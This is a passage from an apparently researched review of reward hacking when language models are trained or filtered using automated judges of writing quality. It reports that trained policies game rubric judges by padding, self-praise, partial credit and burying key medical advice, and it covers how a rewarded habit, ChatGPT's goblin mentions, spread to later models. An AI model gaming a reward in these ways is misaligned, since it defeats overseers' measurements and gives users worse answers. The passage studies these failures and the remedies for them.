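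The habits took hold at very different times. In instruction-following, the policy began exploiting the bonus for specific words at about step 116, the format at step 301 and self-praise at step 478. It found a habit sooner if that habit had tended to appear in good answers early in training. Habits that often accompany good writing, such as vivid description, might therefore be among the first that a policy overdoes, though six runs are weak evidence for a general rule.

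Training also lowered scores on a general writing benchmark, although neither dataset was about writing. The original model scored 4.5. After training on health questions, it scored 4.1 without an added bias and 3.3 with the bonus for self-praise.

### Revising drafts without training the model

A biased judge can make writing worse even when nobody trains on its scores. *On Slop*, a 2026 essay by a blogger who drafts posts with Claude, describes an attempt to repair a paragraph after a reader wrote in about its style. The blogger reduced the paragraph to notes, had a model write five new versions and asked a judge to pick the best. The judge picked one that the blogger thought was worse than the original. It opened with "Here's the puzzle", called a rule of probability "brutal" and ended with "And yet there he is."

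The author then compared human-written text with a model's rewrites, without knowing which was which, and preferred the human text in 90% of cases. The judge chose it in only 5%. By this one reader's standard, the judge's bias toward machine style outweighed its ability to detect quality. The essay suggests that the judge had been trained on that style and so scored it as good writing. It also warns that reversing the judge's choices wouldn't solve the problem, because the lowest-scoring of several drafts might be plain, but it might also be incoherent.

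Two kinds of grader replaced the single judge. A program counted tells from a fixed list, and a panel of language-model critics looked for faulty thinking, each checking for one type. When a critic flagged a sentence, the model rewrote it using the critic's comments. If the rewrite raised the count of tells, the program rejected it and the model tried again. The critics narrowed their focus as the draft improved.

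After six rounds, the count of tells was usually at or near zero. The critics still found problems, but hardly any were serious. In a blind test on 40 new paragraphs, the author clearly preferred the revised versions to a strong model's single rewrite, and picked them over the human originals about as often as expected by chance. The author found the revised example "a bit flat".

This was one person's test of their own method, and the experiments cost about $300 in a month. The author recognized some of the human paragraphs, and with only 40 comparisons, a result close to even could hide a real preference of about 65 to 35. Still, the author chose blind and independently of both graders, so the improvement wasn't just a better score from the program or the critics. A narrow question such as "Does this sentence contradict the previous one?" probably leaves less room for a judge's bias toward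 machine style than "Which version is better?" does. The author thinks the counter is easy to game and avoided optimizing hard against it, whereas a training run would optimize hard.

### When a stronger judge disagrees

A training run may need tens of thousands of gradings, so developers often choose a cheap judge. Several 2026 studies checked what such judges had rewarded by having a different, usually stronger judge grade the trained model's output. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) and *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) study models trained to answer medical and science questions. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) covers those subjects along with dialogue and writing. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) and *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*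 (Ye and Benton, 2026) study models trained to write short stories. The table shows the results before the researchers applied their remedies.

| Study | Task | Training judge | Judge used as a check | When the scores parted | Habit exploited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahmoud and colleagues | Medicine, science | GPT-4o-mini | Panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 | Mid-training; a separate health benchmark peaked at step 200 | Meeting only part of a criterion, or just touching on its topic |
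| Yang and colleagues | Medicine, science | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | About step 240 in medicine and 200 in science | Repeated headers and placeholder lists |
| *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* | Medicine | Doubao-mini | DeepSeek-V4-Pro, using physicians' criteria | Within 50 steps | Naming many items and burying the key advice |
| Motwani and colleagues | Writing (stories) | Copy of the untrained Qwen3-4B | GPT-5.2 | Within a few hundred steps | Repeated phrases, stray tokens |
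| Ye and Benton | Writing (stories) | Qwen3-8B | Claude Opus 4.1 | Within a few hundred steps | Overlong or incoherent stories |

In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the training judge's score climbed to 72%, while the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% and by step 600 had fallen below its level at step 240. If the training judge had been too lenient by a constant amount, that would explain its higher scores but not the fall in the stronger judge's score.

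Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues checked which criteria the training judge had newly begun to count as met, and measured the share of this new credit that all three members of the stronger panel rejected. The share rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With a better training judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend.

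Both training judges made the same kinds of mistakes. They accepted answers that met only part of a criterion, filled in claims the answers never made, or gave credit for addressing a related topic. In fiction, the last mistake might mean deciding that a story's characters have distinct voices just because the story contains dialogue.

A better judge doesn't help if the rubric omits something important. After medical training with GPT-OSS-120B, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts, but the same judges without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4%. On 7-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while relevance fell by 1.10, accuracy by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded the presence of something and less than 9% rewarded the absence of a fault, so the model gained by adding material.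 Copy-editors tend to call irrelevant or padded text slop, so this training probably made the answers more like slop even when the judge applied the rubric well.

Grading every saved model with a panel of strong judges is expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues also tested a signal from the policy itself. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, sampled answers, and measured how much less probable the policy considered those answers without the rubric:

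$$\Delta = \text{average}\big[\log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt}) - \log p(\text{answer}\mid\text{prompt, rubric})\big]$$

Δ is a per-token average that rises toward zero as the policy learns to write according to the rubric. In all four main runs, its correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. A developer could therefore use Δ to decide when to stop a run whose training score is still rising. But the panel used the same rubric, so Δ is unlikely to reveal faults that the rubric leaves out, and nobody has shown that it works for stories.

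### What happened to the stories

Motwani and colleagues compared ordinary rubric training with a curriculum that starts with one criterion, whether a story follows its prompt, and adds another every 100 steps until there are 13. The newest criterion has half the total weight and the older ones share the rest. The reward keeps changing, as it does with Dynalize's evolving penalties, but on a fixed schedule.

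They chose the interval after training models on one criterion at a time for 200 steps. Performance on that criterion kept improving, but overall quality, as judged by GPT-5.2, peaked at about step 100 and then declined. A criterion such as "show, don't tell" may therefore help at first and then do harm if training continues to emphasize it.

The study measured repeated word sequences with Samuel Paech's slop-score software. Lower repetition scores are better. The last column shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred a model's stories to the untrained model's.

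| Model | Repetition score | Preferred to untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen3-4B | 11.51 | – |
| Ordinary rubric reward | 13.58 | 57.5% |
| Curriculum with pairwise comparison | 7.52 | 73.9% |

Repetition rose by 18% under the ordinary rubric reward and fell by 35% under the curriculum. GPT-5.2 still preferred the rubric-trained model's stories to the untrained model's, even though they were more repetitive. Perhaps the stories had improved in other ways, or perhaps repetition had little effect on the judge's choices.

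A few stories from models trained on the ordinary reward also contained stray non-English tokens. In the example that Motwani and colleagues print, the first sentence says that a reporter "had covered small-town oddities for", followed by a meaningless string where the length of time should be. The story then continues in fluent English. Any reader would notice the fault, but none of the 13 criteria explicitly requires every word to make sense.

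Three professional annotators each compared 500 pairs of stories and preferred the curriculum model's to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. This is rare evidence that training with a judge can produce stories that people like better. But the annotators did not compare the curriculum with the ordinary rubric reward, so the evidence that it works better than that reward comes from model judges and the repetition score. The judges' results also weren't fully consistent. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the curriculum model's stories in 59% of direct comparisons with the untrained model's, but gave them slightly lower marks when grading each story separately.

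### Comparing drafts instead of scoring them

The curriculum also used a different kind of reward. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight stories, and the judge compared every pair on one criterion at a time. A story's reward for a criterion was the share of the other seven that it beat. Suppose a story beats five of the seven on the newest criterion, and two and four of the seven on two older ones. Its total reward is

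$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac57+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac27+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac47 \approx 0.57$$

A lenient judge that scores each story separately may eventually give every story full marks, which leaves the policy nothing to learn from. Pairwise comparison prevents this because a win for one story is a loss for another, so the average reward is always one half.

Motwani and colleagues tested comparison and the curriculum separately. The table shows how often GPT-5.2 preferred each trained model's stories to the untrained model's on two sets of prompts. FictionBench is a separate set of story prompts, and Creative Writing v3 is the EQ-Bench test.

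| Training reward | FictionBench | Creative Writing v3 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate scores, full rubric | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| Separate scores, curriculum | 55.7% | 61.4% |
| Separate scores, random criteria dropped | 65.7% | 55.4% |
| Pairwise comparison, full rubric | 69.6% | 68.2% |
| Pairwise comparison, curriculum | 73.9% | 69.3% |

Most of the improvement came from comparing stories. The curriculum added a little more, but only when combined with comparison. These tests may favor models trained on comparisons, because the tests also compare stories. On a third benchmark, which grades each story separately, the full method scored 80.9 and the ordinary rubric reward 80.3. The study reports repetition scores only for the three models in the earlier table, so it is unclear whether comparison or the curriculum reduced repetition.

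Comparison doesn't remove the judge's bias. Motwani and colleagues show that if a judge chooses between two random drafts, the expected gain in true quality over taking a single draft is

$$\text{gain} = \mathbb{E}\big[\,|\Delta|\,(q-\tfrac12)\,\big]$$

where |Δ| is the difference in quality between the drafts and q is the probability that the judge chooses the better one. If the drafts always differ by 0.2 and the judge is right 65% of the time, the gain is 0.03. If it is right only 40% of the time, the result is a loss of 0.02. For very small training steps, they prove that the policy's quality changes in the same direction as this gain. A judge with tastes as far from the reader's as the one in *On Slop* could therefore make the writing worse by comparison too. The number of comparisons also grows roughly with the square of the group size, from 28 pairs for eight stories to 120 for sixteen,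 and the judge repeats them for each criterion.

### Dropping criteria at random

Yang and colleagues tried a way to keep the reward changing that uses fewer resources. At each training step, a program removes a random part of the rubric before calculating the reward, always leaving at least three criteria. All drafts for the same prompt are graded on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are still comparable.

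Dropping criteria at random makes it harder for the policy to raise its reward through one easy criterion. Suppose one draft leads its group by 4 points because of a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. If each criterion has a 50% chance of being dropped, both drafts lead by 2 points on average. But the first draft's lead is either 0 or 4 points, while the second's is between 1 and 3 points seven times in eight, so the policy gets a steadier signal from the draft that is better in several ways. Yang and colleagues offer this as an intuition, not a proven explanation.

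They tested the method on medicine and science. The table shows the stronger judge's scores for a model of 8 billion parameters.

| Training | Medicine, peak | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, peak | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% dropped | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% dropped | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

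Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. In science, the score fell 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped, compared with 21.5 with the full rubric. Stopping the full-rubric run at its peak would have given a better model than continuing with dropout, provided the developer could afford regular checks by the stronger judge. When Yang and colleagues dropped 60% of the criteria in medicine, the late score was slightly worse than with no dropout.

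Near-duplicate criteria weaken the method. If a story rubric asks for "vivid imagery", "sensory detail" and "evocative description", a policy that writes overly ornate prose can collect points for all three. Dropping each criterion half the time removes all three together in only one step out of eight, on average. Yang and colleagues therefore tried dropping similar criteria as a block, which would remove all three half the time. This further improved the stronger judge's scores at every model size.

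The evidence for stories is mixed. In tests by Motwani and colleagues, randomly dropping criteria raised the win rate on FictionBench from 57.5% to 65.7% but lowered it on Creative Writing v3 from 61.1% to 55.4%. Dropout also can't correct a bias that affects the judge's verdict on every criterion, or make the judge check for a fault that the rubric omits.

### Criteria that must hold together

In the invented rubric for the lighthouse story, a draft could make up for a bad ending with a sound, a smell, some weather and some dialogue. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* argues that adding up separate criteria in this way is a main cause of reward hacking in medicine. After ordinary rubric training, a model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both criteria that physicians had written for the case. One criterion required that the advice to see a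 doctor not be buried in verbose text.

The researchers could detect this incentive before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and found that naming an extra item without analyzing it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

Their remedy, the protocol-level rubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups. A group earns its combined weight only if the text meets every criterion in it:

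$$\tilde R = \frac{\sum_k \tilde w_k \prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k \tilde w_k}$$

Here q_i is 1 if the text satisfies criterion i, I_k is the set of criteria in group k, and w̃_k is their total weight. For the lighthouse story, one group might contain the decision and the ending, worth 6 points, and another might contain the four details, worth 4. The draft with the bad ending now scores 0.4 and the draft without the details scores 0.6, so their ranking reverses. In the full method, a language model rewrites each group as a single description and adds a failure clause, which describes a fault that cancels the group's points whatever else the text contains.

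In the medical results for Qwen3-4B below, coverage is the score on detailed criteria of the kind used in training, and appropriateness is the score on physicians' criteria that the researchers kept out of training.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Sum of separate criteria | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Sum, with half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
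| Same criteria in groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers hardly helped, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in appropriateness. Grouping the same criteria and asking the judge for one overall score, which is much simpler, each recovered about a third of the loss. In science, though, those simpler changes recovered at most 3.2 points, compared with 7.5 for the full method. None of the rewards restored the untrained model's level in medicine, because points from different groups still add up and a policy can still raise its score by adding material.

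Writing was the exception in this study. Training on the sum of separate criteria raised a model-judged score on WritingBench from 49.2 to 64.6, and training on protocol-level rubrics raised it to 67.1. On the EQ-Bench creative-writing test, the corresponding scores were 27.9, 35.0 and 37.7. When two judges compared the writing without a rubric, they almost always preferred the model trained on the sum to the untrained one. The researchers don't know why writing improved, though they found that just naming a required item received almost no credit under their writing rubrics.

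These results don't show whether human readers would agree. Language models gave all the scores, and they may all favor the style that the training encouraged. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, repetition rose under an ordinary rubric reward, which shows that model judges can prefer a model's stories even as one kind of slop increases.

Grouping criteria also leaves fewer possible rewards. When the researchers put all the criteria in one group, every draft received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets, so the policy learned nothing from them. A story rubric with large groups could have the same problem, especially if a small model rarely meets every criterion at once.

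### Refreshing a weak judge from expert feedback

Ye and Benton update the judge itself, while the other remedies change how a program uses the judge's verdicts. They trained Qwen3-8B to write stories of about 1,000 words, with another copy as the judge. Claude Opus 4.1 stood in for a human expert and wrote detailed critiques of a limited number of stories. Its instructions discouraged clichés and explicit philosophical musing.

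To find out how much improvement was possible, they first trained a policy directly on the expert's scores, which rose by 39 points on a scale of 100. They then measured what share of that gain each cheaper method achieved:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{\text{score reached}-\text{starting score}}{\text{score with the expert as judge}-\text{starting score}}$$

| Judge during training | Share recovered | Expert gradings saved |
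|---|---|---|
| Weak judge, never updated | 8% | Expert used only to decide when to stop |
| Weak judge, with rubrics rewritten from the expert's critiques | Up to 35% | About 50 times fewer |
| Weak judge, fine-tuned on the expert's critiques | About 80% | Up to 20 times fewer |
| The same, with more critiques | 100% | 3 times fewer |

The first rewrite of the rubric helped, but later versions produced little further improvement, and the policy soon earned nearly full marks on them. Fine-tuning the judge held up much better. The researchers repeated it every few hundred steps on critiques of the policy's latest stories, so the judge kept learning about the policy's new habits.

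The expert's written reasons were essential. A judge trained only to predict the expert's numerical scores agreed well with the expert just after each update, but within 200 steps the policy was exploiting it again. A judge trained on the written feedback alone did as well as one trained on both. An editor could therefore improve a judge by commenting on drafts, without having to score them.

Ye and Benton found a similar pattern when Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for AI alignment research. Fine-tuning recovered the whole gain with a tenth as many expert gradings. Rewritten rubrics recovered about 35%, slightly less than the 39% from a judge that was never updated. A stronger judge may need less guidance from a rubric.

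Recovering 100% of the gain only means doing as well as training directly on scores from Claude Opus, the expert. When the researchers continued that training, the policy's output lost its variety, and they stopped measuring before the collapse became severe. A refreshed judge would presumably also miss the flaws that the expert misses. Human editors might catch some of them, but the smallest fine-tuning setup for stories used 3,000 critiques at the start and 1,500 more at each update. The first batch alone is more than twice the size of the collection of edited paragraphs behind Chakrabarty and colleagues' reward model.

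## Filtering training data, and how a rewarded habit reaches later models

A developer can use a slop score to filter training data instead of using it as a reward. The model then learns to imitate only texts that score below a threshold. These texts may come from the web or from an earlier model. The score is not used during training, but it determines which texts the model learns from, so a flawed score can still do damage if the filter is strict enough.

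### How far a filter moves a model

Suppose a filter keeps a share p of the texts. Each kept text becomes 1/p times as probable as it was, because the same total probability is now spread over fewer texts. The KL divergence averages the logarithm of that ratio, which is the same for every kept text:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \log\frac{1}{p}$$

Keeping the best half of the texts moves the distribution by 0.7 nats, and keeping the best tenth moves it by 2.3. Picking the best of ten drafts moves it by only 1.4 nats, because sometimes none of the ten is in the top tenth.

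The effect of filtering adds up over repeated rounds. If a developer trains a model on the best tenth of its own texts, and does this three times with new texts from each updated model, the total shift is 6.9 nats, the same as keeping only the best thousandth of the original model's texts. This assumes that the model learns each kept set exactly. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, make the same assumption when they use a model's prediction errors to measure the distance between two datasets. A real model learns imperfectly, so it may shift less than the formula suggests, or pick up errors that the filter did not select for.

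Developers already filter training data heavily. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied five common filters to a sample of Common Crawl, a large public collection of web pages. The last column follows from the formula.

| Filter | Share of text kept | Shift in nats |
|---|---|---|
| At least two common English words | 50.4% | 0.7 |
| Little repetition within the page | 45.3% | 0.8 |
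| English only | 28.2% | 1.3 |
| RefinedWeb (these three and similar rules) | 13% | 2.0 |
| DCLM-Baseline (RefinedWeb plus removal of duplicates and a quality classifier) | 2.1% | 3.9 |

The shift measures how much the filter changed the data, which may have little to do with quality. The English filter shifts the distribution more than the repetition filter does, mainly because much of the web is in other languages.

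A slop filter can also favor short stories without its developer intending it. Suppose listed phrases occur at random, on average once every 500 words. A 250-word story then has a 61% chance of containing none, and a 2,000-word story has a 1.8% chance. A filter that rejects any story with a listed phrase would keep the 250-word stories 33 times as often, and a model trained on the results would learn to write shorter stories. Dividing the phrase count by the number of words would remove much of this bias, although a single phrase could still disqualify a very short text.

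### When stricter filtering stops helping

Leo Gao (2021), in *An Empirical Exploration in Quality Filtering of Text Data*, tested how strict a quality filter should be. He scored web pages with a simple classifier trained to tell ordinary Common Crawl pages from OpenWebText2, a collection of pages that Reddit users had linked to. He then built training sets using filters that discarded between 41% and 93% of the documents, and trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on each set. Every set contained 40 gigabytes of text, so stricter filtering did not reduce the amount of training data.

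Average accuracy on 13 language tasks rose, then fell, as the filter became stricter. Some tasks showed no clear trend, but on almost all the tasks the most heavily filtered model was not the best. GPT-3's developers had used a similar classifier to discard about 98.7% of their Common Crawl data, a stricter filter than any Gao tried.

Gao suspected regressional failure, but ordinary noise in the score would only shrink the gains. His second experiment, which measured how much of each filtered set resembled books, points to a different cause. That share stayed roughly level until the filter discarded about 60% of the documents, then dropped sharply. Text resembling medical abstracts began to disappear even earlier. The classifier had learned what Reddit users link to, so a strict threshold removed other kinds of good writing.

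Nait Saada and colleagues found a related problem in newer filters, which use a classifier trained to separate a small set of good documents from a large pool of web text. The filter keeps the pages that the classifier rates most like the good set. As the filter got stricter, 350-million-parameter models trained on the filtered pages usually did better on school science questions. But with most of the good sets tried, the models eventually got worse at predicting the good documents, in some cases worse than a model trained on the unfiltered pool.

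This happens because the classifier ranks pages by the ratio of how common they are in the good set to how common they are in the pool, much as a detector of machine text does with its own two sets. Suppose essays make up 10% of the good set and 5% of the pool, while exam answers make up 1% of the good set and 0.1% of the pool. Exam answers are ten times as common in the good set as in the pool, and essays only twice as common, so exam answers get the higher score. A strict filter would discard the essays, even though they make up far more of the good set. A classifier trained to separate good prose from slop would likewise give its highest scores to whatever is least like slop, which may not be typical of good prose. Nait Saada and colleagues recommend using filters mainly to remove bad data, not to search for a tiny "golden" subset.

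Quality classifiers also respond to style. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) had a language model rewrite 100,000 web documents in the style of Wikipedia and told it to preserve the information. All three classifiers they tested gave the rewritten versions higher scores on average. With a typical threshold of 3 on a scale from 0 to 5, between 5% and just over 7% of the documents would fail before rewriting but pass afterward.

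Some of the bias came from the labels, because such classifiers learn to imitate scores produced by a language model. When people scored 100 documents by the same criteria, their scores averaged 0.77 points lower than a language model's. The researchers had picked documents on which rewriting made a large difference, so the gap may be smaller for ordinary pages. They did not test whether the rewritten pages read like slop, but a filter that prefers a model's rewrite to the original does a poor job of keeping out machine-written prose.

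Filtering still helps many models. In *FinerWeb-10BT* (2025), researchers used a language model to label low-quality lines in web pages, then trained a classifier to remove such lines from a larger collection. Small GPT-2 models trained on the cleaned text scored higher on a test of commonsense reasoning, even with up to 25% less data. The researchers had not yet compared this with removing lines at random.

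The benefit of filtering seems to depend on how much computing power the developer has. Mohri and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters on their sample of about 670 million tokens, with and without the filters. Small or briefly trained models did better on filtered text. Once a model had at least 330 million parameters and had trained for long enough, the unfiltered sample gave better results than all five filtered versions. At every level of computing power, at least two of the other datasets gave better results than the one made with the repetition filter, which comes closest to a slop metric.

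Larger models could even learn from damaged text. When the researchers added pages with their words in random order to the training data, a model with 330 million parameters eventually predicted normal text better than one trained without them. A shuffled page about France still contains both "France" and "Paris", so the model can learn that the two words are related. The model had no advantage on the first word of a document, where it could not yet tell whether the page was shuffled.

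These results don't mean that developers can stop filtering. The researchers estimate that training on a full, unfiltered 240-trillion-token collection would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations to beat RefinedWeb, roughly 2,000 times their estimate for the largest training runs. They also judged models by how well the models predicted other texts, and a model can predict good prose well without writing it when asked for a story. The web pages they used date from before 2023 and probably contain little machine-written text, so the study can't show what happens when a large part of the pool is slop.

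### How ChatGPT came to mention goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a habit that began with a reward and reached the training data of a later model. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar. OpenAI checked for verbal tics, and included "goblin" and "gremlin" at the request of a safety researcher who had come across the words a few times. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, where a single "little goblin" was harmless. OpenAI did not find the increases especially alarming.

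The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and a second investigation found them concentrated among users who had chosen ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. Its instructions included "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", so Nerdy responses used the word about 78 times as often, on average, as other responses.

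The instructions explained only part of this. OpenAI had also trained the model with a reward for following the Nerdy personality. It compared how that reward scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins and outputs for the same task that didn't. In 76.2% of the datasets audited, the reward tended to score the outputs with creatures higher. That figure doesn't show how much higher the scores were.

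OpenAI applied this reward only when the Nerdy instructions were present. Yet as mentions of goblins rose in samples with those instructions, they rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without them, starting from a much lower level.

OpenAI describes a feedback loop that could carry such a habit further:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded texts contain a distinctive word, such as "goblin".
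3. The word becomes more common in the texts that the model writes during training.
4. Developers reuse some of those texts as examples for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate them.
5. The model becomes even more likely to use the word.

The first three steps have the best support, from the audit and from the rising counts during training. The evidence for the fourth is that OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. The fifth is plausible but less certain. GPT-5.5 never offered the Nerdy personality, yet it mentioned the creatures more often than GPT-5.4 did. The fine-tuning examples could explain this, but GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI found the cause, so the faulty reward may have affected the model directly. OpenAI could distinguish the two explanations by training one copy of the model with those examples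 and another without them, but it reports no such test.

A habit can spread beyond its intended setting because training examples rarely show where a behavior should stop. *Chunky Post-Training* (Murray, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports many failures of this kind. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and gave the correct answer as 5+8=13. Some feature of the question had triggered the habit of correcting the user. In Tülu 3, an open model with published training data, the researchers traced many such failures to accidental patterns in particular groups of examples. Similarly, the Nerdy reward encouraged mentions of goblins in one setting, but nothing in it discouraged them elsewhere.

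OpenAI could hardly have predicted where the goblins would turn up. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) tested ways to forecast how training a model to have one trait changes its other traits. The best method assumed that a model would change as other models had after the same training. For supervised fine-tuning, these forecasts had a correlation of only 0.32 with the actual changes. The effects of training that targeted no particular trait had a correlation of 0.58 with the actual changes, so much of the change didn't depend on the intended trait. A developer who adds a style reward therefore needs to measure the model's writing in settings where the reward doesn't apply.

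### Repairing the data by removing words

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward that favored goblins, and filtered creature words out of its training data. Removing the reward was essential because a model trained on the filtered data could otherwise have learned the habit again. Retiring the personality soon reduced goblin mentions in GPT-5.4, but mostly by removing the responses that contained the most goblins. The model could still have the habit in its other responses.

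These changes came too late for GPT-5.5. Employees testing it in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, noticed the goblins at once, so the company added an instruction. Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026) reports that the instruction banned mentions of goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons and other creatures unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the user's question. This hid the habit without removing it from the model. OpenAI also published a command that let users switch the instruction off.

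The word filter has the same basic weaknesses as a list of banned phrases. OpenAI first searched for "goblin" and "gremlin", and found only after further investigation that raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons were part of the same habit. A filter built from the first two words would have left examples with the other creatures in the data, including any creature that nobody had thought to look for. A model can also replace a suppressed word with a new one.

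Filtering out "frog" would cause the opposite problem, because most uses of the word turned out to be legitimate. Suppose that 2,000 training examples mention frogs and that the mention is a verbal tic in 100 of them. Removing every example with the word would discard 1,900 good examples to eliminate 100 bad ones. The later model would learn less about frogs, both in biology and in fairy tales. "Goblin" has legitimate uses too, in fantasy stories and games.

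A better filter would judge whether a creature word suits its context. The company's blog post says only that it filtered data containing creature words, but in a post on X about the investigation, OpenAI (2026) described removing data "where creatures appeared in irrelevant contexts". Filtering by context would keep most mentions of frogs, but it requires a judge that can recognize a pointless metaphor. Neither account includes results from a model trained entirely after the fix, so it is unclear how well the filter worked or how many good examples it removed.

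Removing the words might not remove the habit. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), researchers gave a model a preference for an animal and had it paraphrase texts faithfully. They then trained another copy of the same model on the paraphrases. The second copy's preference for dolphins rose by 19.1 percentage points when the texts were unrelated to the preference, and by 18.1 points when they contradicted it. For eagles, the increases were 11.1 and 12.8 points. Checking the paraphrases for keywords and accuracy did not stop the transfer, so the preference must have passed through some subtler feature of the wording.

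The evidence for this effect, known as subliminal learning, comes mainly from pairs of identical models, and tests between different models have given mixed results. No one in this study tested a habit like using goblins in metaphors. But developers often train a new model on texts from a closely related older one, so it is worth checking whether such habits spread this way. *Can Data Attribution Filter Out Subliminal Learning?* (2026) concludes that data attribution, which estimates how much each training example contributed to a behavior, does not reliably solve the problem either. A developer could instead record which model wrote each text and test that model for unwanted habits before reusing its output.

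### Tracing the lighthouse stories

The goblin investigation relied on OpenAI's private data. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, searched the public training data of OLMo 3, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, for the source of another habit, the repeated use of certain words in stories. They first asked four models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and the Allen Institute, for 20,000 stories, with bare requests such as "Write a story". At least one of 11 words appeared in 88.3% of the stories. "Lighthouse" appeared in 51.2% and "Elias" in 26.5%, and the other words included "Mara", "Elara", "keeper" and "clockmaker".

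The researchers then counted these words in published novels and in OLMo 3's training data. The table gives uses per million words.

| Texts | "Elias" | "Elara" | "Lighthouse" |
|---|---|---|---|
| The models' stories | 2,428 | 1,221 | 3,005 |
| Novels published 2007–2021 | 2.7 | 0.0 | 5.5 |
| Fiction in the pretraining data | 4.0 | 1.2 | 4.6 |
| Fiction in the post-training data | 52.7 | 108 | 10.1 |

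The names are much more common in the post-training data than in novels, which makes that data a likely source. "Lighthouse" is less than twice as common in that data as in novels, yet it appears about 300 times as often in the models' stories as in the post-training stories. Of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data, only 3,053, or about 4%, contain any of the 11 words. Not all of these are lighthouse stories, because the list includes ordinary words such as "baker" and "mayor".

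A filter that looked for the most common kind of story would have missed the lighthouse keeper stories, because most of the post-training stories were about other things, including characters from Japanese media, video games and American cartoons. Many of the stories contained adult content or crude humor. Hamilton and Mimno suggest that training may have steered the model away from copyrighted characters and adult material, leaving the lighthouse keeper as a safe choice, but they did not test this explanation.

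The selection arithmetic shows that a small minority of stories could be enough. To raise a feature's share of texts from a to b, the distribution has to move by at least

$$b\log\frac{b}{a}+(1-b)\log\frac{1-b}{1-a}$$

Going from 3.9% to 88.3% takes about 2.5 nats, the same as keeping only the best 8% of texts. A moderately strict preference for such stories could therefore make them dominant. The comparison is rough because the 88.3% comes from four models given bare requests, while the post-training stories answer many different prompts.

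The words also became more common in the later stages of OLMo 3's post-training data. They appeared in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for direct preference optimisation and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This fits the idea that preferences amplified the habit, but Hamilton and Mimno counted only the chosen stories in the preference pairs. If the words were just as common in the rejected stories, the pairs would have done little to encourage them.

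Mozo Quesada and colleagues describe the study as tracing the pattern all the way back to its source documents. The study found where the words occur, but did not show that those 3,053 stories caused the habit. Testing that would require retraining OLMo 3 without them. Little would be lost by removing so few stories, though the model might start producing another stock character in another quiet setting.
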